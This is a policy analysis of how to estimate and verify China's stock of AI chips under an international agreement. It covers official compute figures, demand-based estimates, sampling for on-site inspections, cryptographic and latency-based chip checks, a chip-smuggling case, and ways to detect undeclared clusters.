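Chinese agencies' figures also differ. Xinhua (2026) reports an official figure of 2,185 exaflops for the end of June 2026, but the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 for the same date, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast by IDC and Inspur that implies about 1,370 exaflops for 2025, 14% below the official number for that year.

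The declared totals grow suspiciously fast between reports. The industry ministry counted 788 exaflops in June 2025 (Huanqiu, *2025中国算力大会*, 2025) and 2,592 in September 2026, up 146% in a year (周 and 赵, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026). That growth rate implies about 1,050 exaflops in September 2025. To reach the National Data Administration's figure of 1,590 by December, China would have had to add about 540,000 H100e in three months, roughly what Epoch AI thinks Huawei produced in all of 2025. The Administration probably counts more facilities or more kinds of chip than the ministry does, though owners may also have switched on chips they had been storing.

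Despite these problems, the official figure is useful evidence. ChinaTalk's articles do not use it, and it comes from facilities in China rather than from sellers, so its closeness to the expected stock of 1.7 million is mildly encouraging. Beijing would also find it awkward to declare 1.2 million H100e after publishing a capacity equal to 1.6 million. But officials may count hardware that ChinaTalk leaves out, such as gaming cards, and miss chips still in boxes and at military sites. These errors could offset each other, making the official figure match the expected stock by coincidence.

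More detailed data underlie the total. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025) reported that the state's monitoring platform could observe 857,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, or 54% of the official capacity. By March 2026 the share had reached about 72% (CGTN, 2026). CCPIT puts the number of monitored facilities at 1,129, which works out to an average of about 770 H100e each.

United Daily News (2026) reports in *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* that the national system of identifier codes had issued 11.98 million codes covering 362 exaflops by September 2026. That averages about 30 teraflops per code, a fifth of the 16-bit speed of an H20, so most codes cannot represent whole AI chips.

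### Working back from demand

ChinaTalk's demand-based estimate, published alongside the supply-side one, has three steps:

1. Running models for users keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips on this work are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs 431,000 H100e for it.
2. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each H100e supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs another 128,000.
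3. Together these make about 558,000 H100e, the fewest chips that could do the work. Dividing by 20%, the assumed share of the whole fleet in use at any moment, gives 2.8 million.

Most of the inputs are educated guesses. The largest item in the first step is 50,000 H100e for business customers. ChinaTalk starts from OpenAI's disclosure that some 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens (word fragments processed by language models) in a year, and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, OpenAI alone would need about 41,000 H100e to serve them. ChinaTalk then adds other American suppliers and assumes that Chinese business demand is 40% of the American total. For training, it starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and adds 50%, assuming that Chinese laboratories under-report.

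The assumed 20% utilisation rate has the largest effect on the result. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), from a state research institute, says utilisation differs widely between AI computing centres and is a particular problem at those built by local governments. Utilisation also changes over time. ChinaTalk's *China's weird chip surplus explained* described a temporary glut in early 2025, after many companies had stopped training new models and before demand from users was high enough to absorb the spare chips. A demand-based estimate made then would have missed much of the stock.

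The last step also seems to count idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 H100e already includes idle chips. The computing power in use would be the 237,000 H100e from the first step plus a yearly average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing that sum by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published 2.8 million. The published figure would be right only if about 10% of the chips were in use.

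Official token counts show how uncertain the first step is. China processed about 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to the Fujian government (2026). At the rate ChinaTalk uses for business customers, 100 trillion tokens a day would require 5.2 million H100e, almost twice its estimate of the entire stock. But ChinaTalk also estimates that 300 million casual users, each sending 1,000 tokens a day, need only about 1,000 H100e. That implies 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour, and at this rate 100 trillion tokens a day would require about 330,000 H100e. Models differ greatly in size, and reading a token usually takes less computing time than writing one, so estimating chip numbers from a token count requires details of the workload.

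ChinaTalk's two writers worked separately and compared results only after they had finished, which rules out deliberate adjustment. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later described the two methods as converging on 2.5 to 2.8 million. But the demand method could have agreed with any supply estimate from 1.9 to 5.6 million, so the match is weak confirmation. The 20% figure rests on people's sense of how idle Chinese chips are, which may depend on how many chips they believe China has. If so, the estimates are less independent than they look.

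The demand estimate also covers work done on rented chips abroad, so it should be compared with ChinaTalk's full figure of 2.8 million H100e, which includes about a million H100e of remote access. It cannot show how many of the chips are in China. It is most useful as a minimum. If China declared only 300,000 H100e, inspectors could reasonably ask how its AI companies served their users, but none of the three declarations tested above is low enough to raise that question.

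### Which records would narrow the range most

The formula for combining the ranges also shows how much each kind of record could help. This table assumes that new records settle one source completely and leave the others unchanged.

| Source settled | Width of the 90% interval in H100e | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 million | |
| Smuggled chips | 580,000 | 58% |
| Domestic output | 1.17 million | 14% |
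| Legal imports | 1.34 million | 1% |

Records on smuggled chips would help most, but no single archive contains them. Inspectors could start with Southeast Asian companies that imported large numbers of Nvidia chips, checking the sellers' serial numbers against a physical count. Accounting for the roughly 111,000 H100e apparently missing at Megaspeed would remove an uncertainty more than half as wide as the interval for legal imports.

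Investigators could also use serial numbers from proven smuggling cases to test the declaration. Suppose they have 1,000 serial numbers of chips known to have reached China, and do not tell Beijing which ones. If 700 appear in the register, the register probably includes about 70% of smuggled chips. If it lists 450,000 H100e of foreign chips with no record of a legal sale, the true total of such chips would be about 640,000 H100e. This works only if the chips in known cases are typical of smuggled chips. Owners who have read about their supplier in the news might be especially careful to hide their chips or remove the serial numbers.

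Packaging records from Huawei and the other Chinese makers come next. They would mainly raise the low end of the range, from about 1.4 to 1.55 million H100e before losses, which would make a declaration of 1.2 million much harder to defend. The monitoring platform's data on individual facilities may be the easiest to obtain because Beijing already has them. They would help inspectors check large commercial sites but are unlikely to include hidden chips.

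Repair and scrapping records could remove perhaps 100,000 H100e of uncertainty from the total, or more if China claimed heavy losses. Nvidia's records of legal sales would barely reduce that uncertainty, but without them nobody can tell which of the foreign chips in the register were smuggled.

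## Checking the chips at declared sites

A declared total can agree with the outside estimates even if many of the declared chips do not exist or are not at the declared sites. To check, inspectors have to visit the sites on the register and compare the entries with the machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out a procedure for American officials to check whether exported chips are still with their authorised buyers. Most of the procedure would also work for a baseline in China.

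### One inspection from start to finish

Take the invented site from the sample register entry, a hall in Guizhou with 1,000 declared H20s. Of these, 960 are in 120 servers, 30 are in boxes and 10 are broken. An inspection might run as follows:

1. Before the visit, the owner sends its inventory list, rack map, purchase records and delivery logs, and names the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors check that these documents agree with one another and with the register. If the delivery logs show only 800 H20s arriving, they already have a question to ask.
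2. On arrival, they post people at the exits and loading docks, and all movement of equipment stops until they leave.
3. They walk through the whole building, including any rooms that the rack map leaves out, and count every server and box. This may turn up racks that nobody declared.
4. They draw a random sample of register entries. Drawing it this late leaves staff no time to prepare the chosen chips. Each government can contribute a random number, and a published rule can turn the two numbers into a list of entries, so that neither side controls the choice.
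5. Staff shut down and open the chosen servers while the inspectors watch. The inspectors read the serial number on each chip, compare it with the register and look for signs that someone has moved the label.
6. They switch the server back on and run a test program of their own. A genuine H20 should work at an H20's speed and draw a matching amount of power.
7. They seal the servers and boxes or leave cameras behind, and write a report listing each discrepancy and the owner's explanation.

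The test program also detects fast chips declared as slower ones. An H100 declared as an H20, a model from the same Nvidia generation, would add only 0.15 H100e to the declared total instead of 1. Inspectors should load the software themselves, because an owner could otherwise limit the chip's speed during the visit.

If an owner has several sites, inspectors also need to prevent chips from being moved between them and counted twice. Five hundred chips could pass inspection in one city on Monday, then be moved, relabeled, and passed again in another city on Thursday. Inspecting both sites at once or sealing the chips in the first city would prevent this.

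Declared sites also need seals and cameras because chips can be removed after inspectors have verified them. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

Some mismatches will be innocent. If staff replace a chip and forget to record it, the serial number in the register will be wrong even though the number of chips is right. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, the Guizhou site would replace four or five chips a year, and China as a whole about 18,000. Inspectors therefore need the maintenance logs, and the parties need to agree how many unexplained mismatches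 will trigger a full count of the site.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to open every server. A standard formula gives the number of checks they need:

n = (1 − (1 − P)^(1/M)) × (N − (M − 1)/2)

- N is the number of entries on the list.
- M is the number of false entries that the inspectors want to be able to catch. An entry is false if the chip is missing or differs from its description.
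- P is the chance that the sample contains at least one false entry.
- n is the number of entries to check.

The formula comes from the probability that a sample misses every false entry. Each false entry has about an n/N chance of being sampled, so the sample misses all M of them with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^M. Setting this equal to 1 − P and solving for n gives the formula, except for the term (M − 1)/2, a small correction needed because inspectors never check the same entry twice.

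For a list of 100,000 chips and a 95% chance of detection, the results are:

| False entries | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 298 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The sample size depends mostly on the share of false entries and hardly on the length of the list. If 1% of the entries are false, inspectors need 298 checks for a list of 100,000 chips and 299 for a list of 4 million.

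For a national register, the acceptable number of false entries depends on what the missing chips could do. The significant quantity calculated earlier for a training limit of 10²⁶ operations was 13,000 H100e. If the missing chips were all H100s, inspectors who made about 920 checks across a register of 4 million would probably find at least one false entry. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the significant quantity was 130 H100e, and inspectors would need about 91,000 checks.

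A sample with no errors can't rule out a small number of false entries. Inspectors who find nothing wrong in 298 checks can be fairly confident that fewer than 1,000 of the 100,000 entries are false. But if 300 were false, they would have about a 40% chance of finding nothing. The figure of 298 also assumes that inspectors recognise every false entry they check. If they missed half of them, they would need about 600 checks for the same confidence.

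### Dividing the sample by chip and by site

A single national sample can include too few of the most powerful chips. Suppose a list of 100,000 chips has 90,000 H20s and 10,000 H200s, and 100 of the H200s are missing. A random sample of 298 chips would include about 30 H200s and have only a 26% chance of catching a missing one. Inspectors can avoid this by stratifying, or sampling each type of chip separately. If they checked 294 H200s and 298 H20s, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry in either group if 1% of that group's entries were false. This roughly doubles the number of checks, but the 100 missing H200s have as much computing power as about 670 H20s.

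Inspectors should sample sites as well as chips, because an owner who hides chips may take them all from one building. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread over 50 sites and only one site has false entries. If inspectors save on travel by visiting just ten sites at random, they have an 80% chance of missing that site, however many chips they check at the ten they visit. They should visit every large site at least once and choose at random among the small ones.

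The 95% in the formula applies only to the accuracy of the register, because a sample drawn from the register can't reveal chips missing from it. Inspectors walking through a declared site may find undeclared racks there, but not undeclared sites elsewhere.

### Why a label does not prove that a chip is there

The Supermicro case shows how someone can defeat an inspection that relies on labels. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical replicas, after the real ones had gone to China. Supermicro's compliance team audited the warehouse in August 2025, and some of the same dummies later appeared at a US Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded two men who, before that inspection, allegedly used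 a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, put them on the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything.

The checks failed because of people as well as labels. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*, reports an allegation that one auditor was away enjoying entertainment paid for by the company he was supposed to audit, and that the contractor Ting-Wei Sun took photos and videos of the dummies for him. Avellar and Grunewald add that, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

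Sun's guilty plea covers a conspiracy to obstruct justice, as AsiaOne reported, but the co-founder Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

Checking more labels would have made no difference, because the labels could all match the paperwork. But switching on even a few servers would probably have exposed the fraud. If nine in ten servers in a warehouse are dummies, testing two at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one dummy. Inspectors should improve each check before adding more checks.

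Several precautions follow from the case. Inspectors should choose which boxes to open, set up a power supply for testing boxed servers, and use their own equipment. They should check the identity papers of everyone they meet against the names they received beforehand. They should refuse hospitality and never accept the owner's pictures in place of a visit. Teams that include people from both governments would be harder to bribe, since a dishonest member would have to fool the others.

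### Electronic identity checks

Many recent AI chips have a built-in identity that is much harder to copy than a sticker. The maker builds a secret number, called a private key, into each chip and publishes a matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, which the chip combines with its private key to produce a signature. The inspector then uses the public key to check that the signature came from that chip. Because the random number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old signature.

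Checking running chips can be quick, because software can query thousands of them at once. Inspectors could then do the slower physical checks on a sample, looking especially for servers whose chips did not respond. Avellar and Grunewald likewise suggest screening chips by serial number and confirming them with a signature from the powered-on chip.

The check fails if someone extracts the private key, because any computer holding the key can then pose as the chip. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem. CNAS cautions that chipmakers do not typically design these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, which a Chinese state laboratory would be.

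Inspectors also need a trustworthy list of public keys. Nvidia could supply one for its own chips, but Beijing might not trust an American company's list, and Washington would have even less reason to trust one from Huawei. A dishonest maker could add keys for chips that do not exist. Inspectors could avoid relying on the makers by collecting each chip's public key during the first visit, with the chip in front of them, and accepting only that key for the chip afterwards.

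### Using delays to check location

A signed reply can also help to show where a chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the random number and measures how long the reply takes:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, receives a signed reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, some 1,700 kilometres from Guiyang, would need at least 11 milliseconds to reply.

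Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance in this example is probably below 400 kilometres. But this estimate is easier to cheat than the speed-of-light limit, because it assumes normal network speeds. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use a private high-speed connection to make a chip seem closer than it is. Even that connection could not bring the reply from Beijing below 11 milliseconds. An owner can always delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, so a slow reply is only weak evidence of where the chip is.

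The method is too coarse to confirm an address. Chongqing is a little over 300 kilometres from Guiyang, so a reply after 4 milliseconds could come from either city. Each millisecond a chip needs to produce its signature adds 150 kilometres to the maximum possible distance. Landmarks closer to the data centres would help, but someone who gained control of a landmark could falsify its measurements.

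This coarseness is less of a problem for export controls, where the aim is often just to show that a chip is outside China. An inventory within China has to show that a chip is in a declared hall rather than a secret one across town, which requires seals, cameras or repeat visits. Chips that are switched off cannot reply, so delay measurements cannot locate boxed chips, which could be a large part of the stock.

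### What existed by late 2026

Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program on their servers, and the program reads operating data and sends it to a service Nvidia runs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service uses this data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

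On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia had not said what would happen to customers who did not comply. Nvidia had shipped 7 million H100, H200 and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so 100,000 is less than 1.5% of the chips the tool might cover.

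The tool runs on three generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but according to TecnoAndroid it checks hardware identity cryptographically only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This limits its use for a Chinese baseline, because about 80% of the chips that Nvidia and AMD legally sold to China were H20s and H800s, which are Hopper chips. The A100 and A800 are older still. Most of the Blackwell chips in China were presumably smuggled there, and their owners are the least likely to connect them to an Nvidia service. Hopper chips may be capable of more than the tool uses, since Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype of delay-based location on the H100.

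It is unclear whether Huawei's Ascends or other Chinese chips can give signed replies that a foreign inspector could check. These chips make up about half of the computing power in China, so electronic checks cannot yet be the main method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that states may have to replace AI chips that are not secure enough, or could instead attach separate monitoring devices to existing chips. Many of these devices do not exist yet.

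The proposed US Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track exported chips and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was not yet law at that date.

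The industry disagrees about whether tracking is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could track chips, though never in writing. Nvidia's decision to make its own tool compulsory supports Foster's account, at least for newer chips, but does not show that the tool would withstand a government determined to defeat it.

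Chinese officials have objected to tracking features on security grounds. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, which would let outsiders secretly access or control the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Even if that is true, the regulator's concern is reasonable, because a program that reports a chip's location to an American company could also reveal how much a Chinese laboratory uses its machines.

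A baseline could avoid some of this conflict. Both governments could inspect the code and run the landmarks together, and the chips could send their replies to a machine inside the data centre that has no connection to Nvidia. The inspectors need only each chip's identity and the delay in its reply, so the program should not collect anything else.

### Visits, video and returned chips

On-site visits are expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald compare them with several substitutes. They based the access and strength ratings in this table on judgement, not tests.

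| Method | Main cost | Access | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | Travel and inspectors' time | Invasive | High |
| Fixed cameras | Installation and secure equipment | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Medium |
| Live video tour directed by an inspector | Staff time on both sides | Relatively invasive | Medium |
| Random return of chips | Shipping, and offices to receive chips | Relatively invasive | High |
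| Delay-based location | Under $1 million for software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks | Not invasive | High |

These ratings cover evasion of export controls by smugglers and state-linked buyers. Some are too favorable for an inventory inside China, where the government itself might help deceive inspectors.

Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, and AI can now generate false footage in real time. Inspectors can make deception harder by asking staff to do unexpected things on camera, such as holding up a code or opening a particular server. Fixed cameras can digitally sign their footage, and each can be placed in view of another so that any tampering is recorded. Video therefore seems better suited to monitoring chips after an initial visit than to replacing that visit.

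A return request lists a few chips by serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to an office where inspectors can examine them. Inspectors would detect dummies without having to enter the data centre. For a site in Malaysia, the short deadline also makes it difficult for the owner to fetch a chip from China. But within China, a courier could bring a chip from almost any secret site in that time, so returned chips would show that the declared chips exist but not that they are at the declared sites.

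Return requests could still save many visits to small sites. An owner with 40 declared chips could send in three of them, and inspectors would travel only if one failed to arrive or looked wrong. Owners would lose the use of a server for a few days, though inspectors could lend them replacement chips. The requests would work badly for chips without serial numbers, so inspectors would first have to tag those on site.

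The best way to make a first national count is probably to visit every large and medium site, use return requests and occasional visits for small ones, and install seals or cameras afterwards. Delay measurements could then give early warning when a chip moves a long way or stops replying.

### How many inspectors a national round would need

There seems to be no published estimate of the work involved, but a rough one is possible:

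inspector-days = sites × (fixed days per site + servers checked per site ÷ servers one inspector checks per day)

The fixed days cover travel, reading documents, securing the building and writing the report. If two inspectors working together need 20 minutes to open, read, test and seal an eight-chip server, they finish 24 servers in an eight-hour day, or 12 per inspector.

The reported 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips can serve as the count of large sites. The national monitoring platform covers 1,129 facilities, and if these include the 42 large sites, 1,087 medium sites remain. Nobody has published a count of small clusters, so the 5,000 below is a guess. At the sizes in the table, the three groups would hold about 4.1 million chips in total, close to ChinaTalk's tally.

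At each large site, the inspectors check enough servers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry if 1% of entries are false. At each medium site, they check enough to have the same chance if about 5% are false. At small sites, they check everything. They sample by server because someone who removes chips is likely to take whole servers.

| Sites | Number | Servers at each | Servers checked | Fixed days | Inspector-days per site | Total |
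|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 42 | 5,000 | 290 | 10 | 34 | 1,400 |
| Medium | 1,087 | 250 | 54 | 4 | 8.5 | 9,200 |
| Small | 5,000 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Total | 6,129 | | | | | 20,700 |

About 100 inspectors, each spending 200 days a year in the field, could finish in a year. Finishing within 120 days, the time the draft by Scher and colleagues allows for submitting a register, would take about 315 inspectors. Neither figure includes interpreters, Chinese escorts or laboratory staff.

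If checking each server took twice as long, the round would need about 29,000 inspector-days, only 40% more. Checking every server at every site would take about 55,000 inspector-days, which is expensive but not absurd for an agreement this important.

The total depends more on the number of small sites, which account for almost half of the work in the table but hold only about 6% of the chips. If there were 20,000 small sites instead of 5,000, the total would rise to about 51,000 inspector-days. Visiting a random 500 of the 5,000 would cut it to about 11,700 inspector-days. If about 30 of the small sites had submitted false declarations, that sample would still have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

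Inspectors could be harder to recruit than the totals suggest. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has extremely limited resources, and Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited private auditors do much of the checking for American exports. A baseline could also use private technicians, but the chips' owners should not choose or pay them. The inspectors would also have to work quickly or seal chips as they go, because owners could move chips between inspected and uninspected sites during a round that lasts a year.

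## Searching for undeclared chips

Inspectors need evidence from outside the register to find undeclared chips. The available evidence depends mostly on whether the chips are running and how many are in one place.

| Sign | Large running cluster | Small running cluster | Chips in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Megawatts, day and night | Similar to a shop or an office | None |
| Heat | Large coolers outside the building | Ordinary air conditioning | None |
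| Building | Substation, backup generators, cooling plant | One room or one floor | Any dry warehouse |
| Network traffic | Heavy if it serves users or works with other sites | Light | None |
| Purchases | Chips, transformers, switches and fibre | A few servers | Chips only |
| People | Hundreds, including builders | A handful | A few |

### Power, heat and buildings

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, an H20 up to 400 and a B200 up to 1,000. As before, the table below doubles these figures to include the rest of the facility's power use, and gives the results in megawatts. The comparisons in the last column are approximate and use the H100 figures.

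| Cluster in H100e | If H100s | If H20s | If B200s | Ordinary site with similar demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 | 530 | 80 | Aluminium smelter making 90,000 tonnes a year |
| 10,000 | 14 | 53 | 8 | Cement works making 1.2 million tonnes a year |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 0.8 | Mid-sized hospital |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.08 | Large supermarket |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 | Less than one fast charger for electric cars |

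Slow chips are easier to find because a cluster of H20s needs almost seven times as much power as a cluster of B200s with the same computing capacity in H100e. A state choosing which chips to hide would therefore prefer to hide its newest ones.

National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal undeclared chips. If 5% of the 1.8 million H100e inside China were missing from the register, they would draw about 126 megawatts, assuming they were all H100s. That is about 0.01% of China's average demand, which is more than 1,100 gigawatts. Meters at individual sites are much more useful. A training cluster draws power day and night, and its demand can rise or fall sharply when thousands of chips pause or restart together. Meta's engineers described swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3. But the meters belong to Chinese grid companies, and a foreign government would see the readings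 only if Beijing shared them or a spy obtained them.

Satellites can look for the heat from undeclared clusters without China's permission. Nearly all of the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. If the heat from a 14-megawatt cluster were spread over one hectare, about one pixel of the thermal images from the American Landsat satellites, it would come to 1,400 watts per square metre, more than the midday sun delivers. Much of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapour, so the surface warms far less than this suggests. A 1.4-megawatt cluster would produce only 140 watts per square metre over the same area, which a dark roof in summer could easily hide.

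An owner can also put the cluster where heat and heavy power lines look normal. A 14-megawatt cluster at a smelter that already uses 140 megawatts would raise the site's demand by only a tenth. Construction is harder to disguise, and archived satellite images may show the transformers and coolers arriving. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments use their intelligence services to locate clusters before an agreement takes effect, while owners have less reason to hide them.

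They judge that intelligence services can probably already locate data centres of around 10,000 H100e. Their timetable fits this, starting with clusters above that size on day 1 and reaching the smallest within two years. These are judgements and targets, not test results. The timetable also relies on each government searching its own territory, so it is a poor guide to how long a foreign intelligence service would need to find clusters that Beijing was hiding.

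A blind trial could test the 10,000 figure. Analysts would receive satellite images of a province and try to find data centres whose locations the organisers already knew. The organisers would count the data centres the analysts missed and the smelters and cold stores they mistook for data centres. Scher and colleagues call for pilot projects in verification using satellite data and open sources, and this would be a good first one. However, the trial would overstate how well analysts can find hidden data centres, because nobody tried to hide most of the known ones.

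False alarms could be a bigger problem than misses. Suppose that analysts screen 10,000 industrial sites, five of which hide a cluster. If they catch 80% of the hidden clusters and wrongly flag 2% of the innocent sites, they will have a list of 204 sites, of which four hide clusters. A second, independent sign would shorten the list. If purchase records for network equipment point to 80% of the real clusters and 5% of the false alarms, about 13 sites remain, of which three hide clusters, and inspectors could visit them all.

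### Small clusters

The significant quantity calculated earlier for a training limit of 10²⁶ operations is 13,000 H100e. A hidden stock of that size could sit in one building that draws 18 megawatts or in 13 buildings that draw 1.4 megawatts each. Satellites have a fair chance of finding the 18-megawatt building but very little chance of finding the smaller ones.

Splitting the chips among several sites creates a different sign, network traffic, because the sites have to exchange data to train one model. How much they exchange depends on the training method. If two sites training a model with 100 billion parameters, sent as one byte each, exchanged a full copy every ten seconds, the link would carry 80 gigabits a second, which a network operator would notice. If they exchanged a copy only once an hour, the average would fall to 0.22 gigabits a second, about as much as an ordinary office building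 might use. Less frequent exchange can make the training less effective, but a violator may accept that. China's network operators are also state companies, so foreign inspectors would need their cooperation to see any traffic that stays inside the country.

The best evidence of small clusters is therefore likely to come from purchase records and people who know about them. Chinese police and regulators are far better placed than foreigners to collect this evidence, as long as Beijing wants to find the clusters.

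### Chips in storage

Stored chips are the hardest to find. Boxed servers holding 10,000 H100s fill about 1,250 pallets, which fit in an ordinary warehouse. Without the servers, the chips might fit in a few shipping containers. Chips in storage produce no heat or traffic, and a guard may not know what is in the boxes.

The owner has to install the chips before using them, which gives inspectors a second chance to find them. A hall with enough power and cooling for thousands of chips takes much longer to build than to fill, so inspectors can watch for halls that are ready but partly empty. A declared data centre with 20 megawatts of capacity and 8 megawatts of equipment could hold about 8,500 more H100s. An agreement could require owners to report spare capacity and let inspectors return at short notice to check whether it is still unused.

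This second chance is more useful when the training limit is high than when it is low. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the 13,000 H100e 90 days and require 18 megawatts. For a run of 10²⁴ operations, 130 H100e could finish in the same time using about as much power as a supermarket, and no one would notice them being installed.

### Testing the register with outside serial numbers

Records of past sales exist whether a chip is running or in a box, so they can reveal stored chips that satellites cannot. The test described earlier for smuggled chips also works for the whole register. Investigators collect serial numbers of chips in China from sources that Beijing does not control, such as sellers, repair firms and court files, and look for them in the register:

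estimated total = declared chips × serial numbers collected ÷ serial numbers found in the register

Suppose 450 of 500 collected serial numbers appear in the register. The register then covers about 90% of China's chips. If it lists 1.5 million chips, the true total is about 1.67 million, and roughly 167,000 are missing from the register.

If the 500 serial numbers are independent, the 90% interval for coverage runs from 87.8% to 92.2%, which gives a total of 1.63 to 1.71 million chips. But serial numbers often come in batches. If the 500 came from ten shipments of 50, and each buyer declared either the whole shipment or none of it, the sample would effectively be ten shipments, nine of them declared. The interval for coverage would then run from about 61% to 99%, and the total could be from 1.5 to 2.5 million.

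Bias is worse than sampling error because more data do not remove it. The formula assumes that the chips investigators know about are as likely to be in the register as the ones they don't. Chips with good sales records are probably more likely to be there, since their owners know that others could expose a false declaration. In this invented example, all 500 serial numbers come from the first group:

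| Group | Chips in China | Declared | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with sales records | 1.5 million | 1.35 million | 90% |
| Smuggled chips | 500,000 | 150,000 | 30% |
| Total | 2 million | 1.5 million | 75% |

The test still gives an estimate of 1.67 million, but 500,000 chips are missing, three times as many as that estimate implies. Collecting 5,000 serial numbers instead of 500 would narrow the interval to between 1.65 and 1.68 million without making the estimate more accurate.

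Investigators can reduce the bias by testing each group separately. If they also had 40 serial numbers from smuggling cases and found 12 in the register, they would estimate that the register covers 30% of smuggled chips. With so few serial numbers, the interval is about 18% to 42%, so the 150,000 declared smuggled chips would imply a total between 360,000 and 830,000, a wide range that includes the right answer.

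Beijing should seal the register, using the fingerprints described earlier, before it sees the list of serial numbers and looks them up. Otherwise, it could add exactly those chips to the register. Each test also shows Beijing which smuggling routes the investigators know about, leaving them with fewer secrets for later tests.

### Purchase records and exposed servers

Chinese public institutions publish many of their purchases, and these records can serve as an outside list. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* names some buyers of the 56 restricted chips mentioned earlier. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, which awarded a contract that included four A100s for a communications management platform. C4ADS also found that restricted chips are often buried in large orders covering many products, and are often sold by regional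 resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

Such records are easy to misread. Shanghai Maritime University's request for two A800s and ten gaming cards was a tender that had not yet led to a contract, so it does not show that the university received them. The amounts are also small. Four A100s come to about 1.25 H100e, and under a threshold of 16 H100e the institute might not have to declare them. To show that a buyer had passed the threshold, investigators would have to add up everything it had acquired over several years. The records are still useful because they include names and dates, and an inspector can ask the institute to produce its four chips.

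Careless network settings can also expose chips. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava saw them through DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that data centres install to monitor server health. Outsiders can often reach the program over the internet, sometimes without a password. Its readings normally include each chip's model and a unique identifier, so inspectors could check whether those chips are in the register.

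Thirty-two B300s fill four servers and amount to about 80 H100e, five times the draft's threshold. Lava could not tell where the servers are, and part of China Telecom's network is outside China. The chips may also belong to someone else, because China Telecom houses equipment for its customers. The method finds only chips whose operators left the program exposed, and operators can close it off in minutes once they read about it in the news. A scan can therefore show that some chips are missing from a register, but finding none is only weak evidence that the register is complete.

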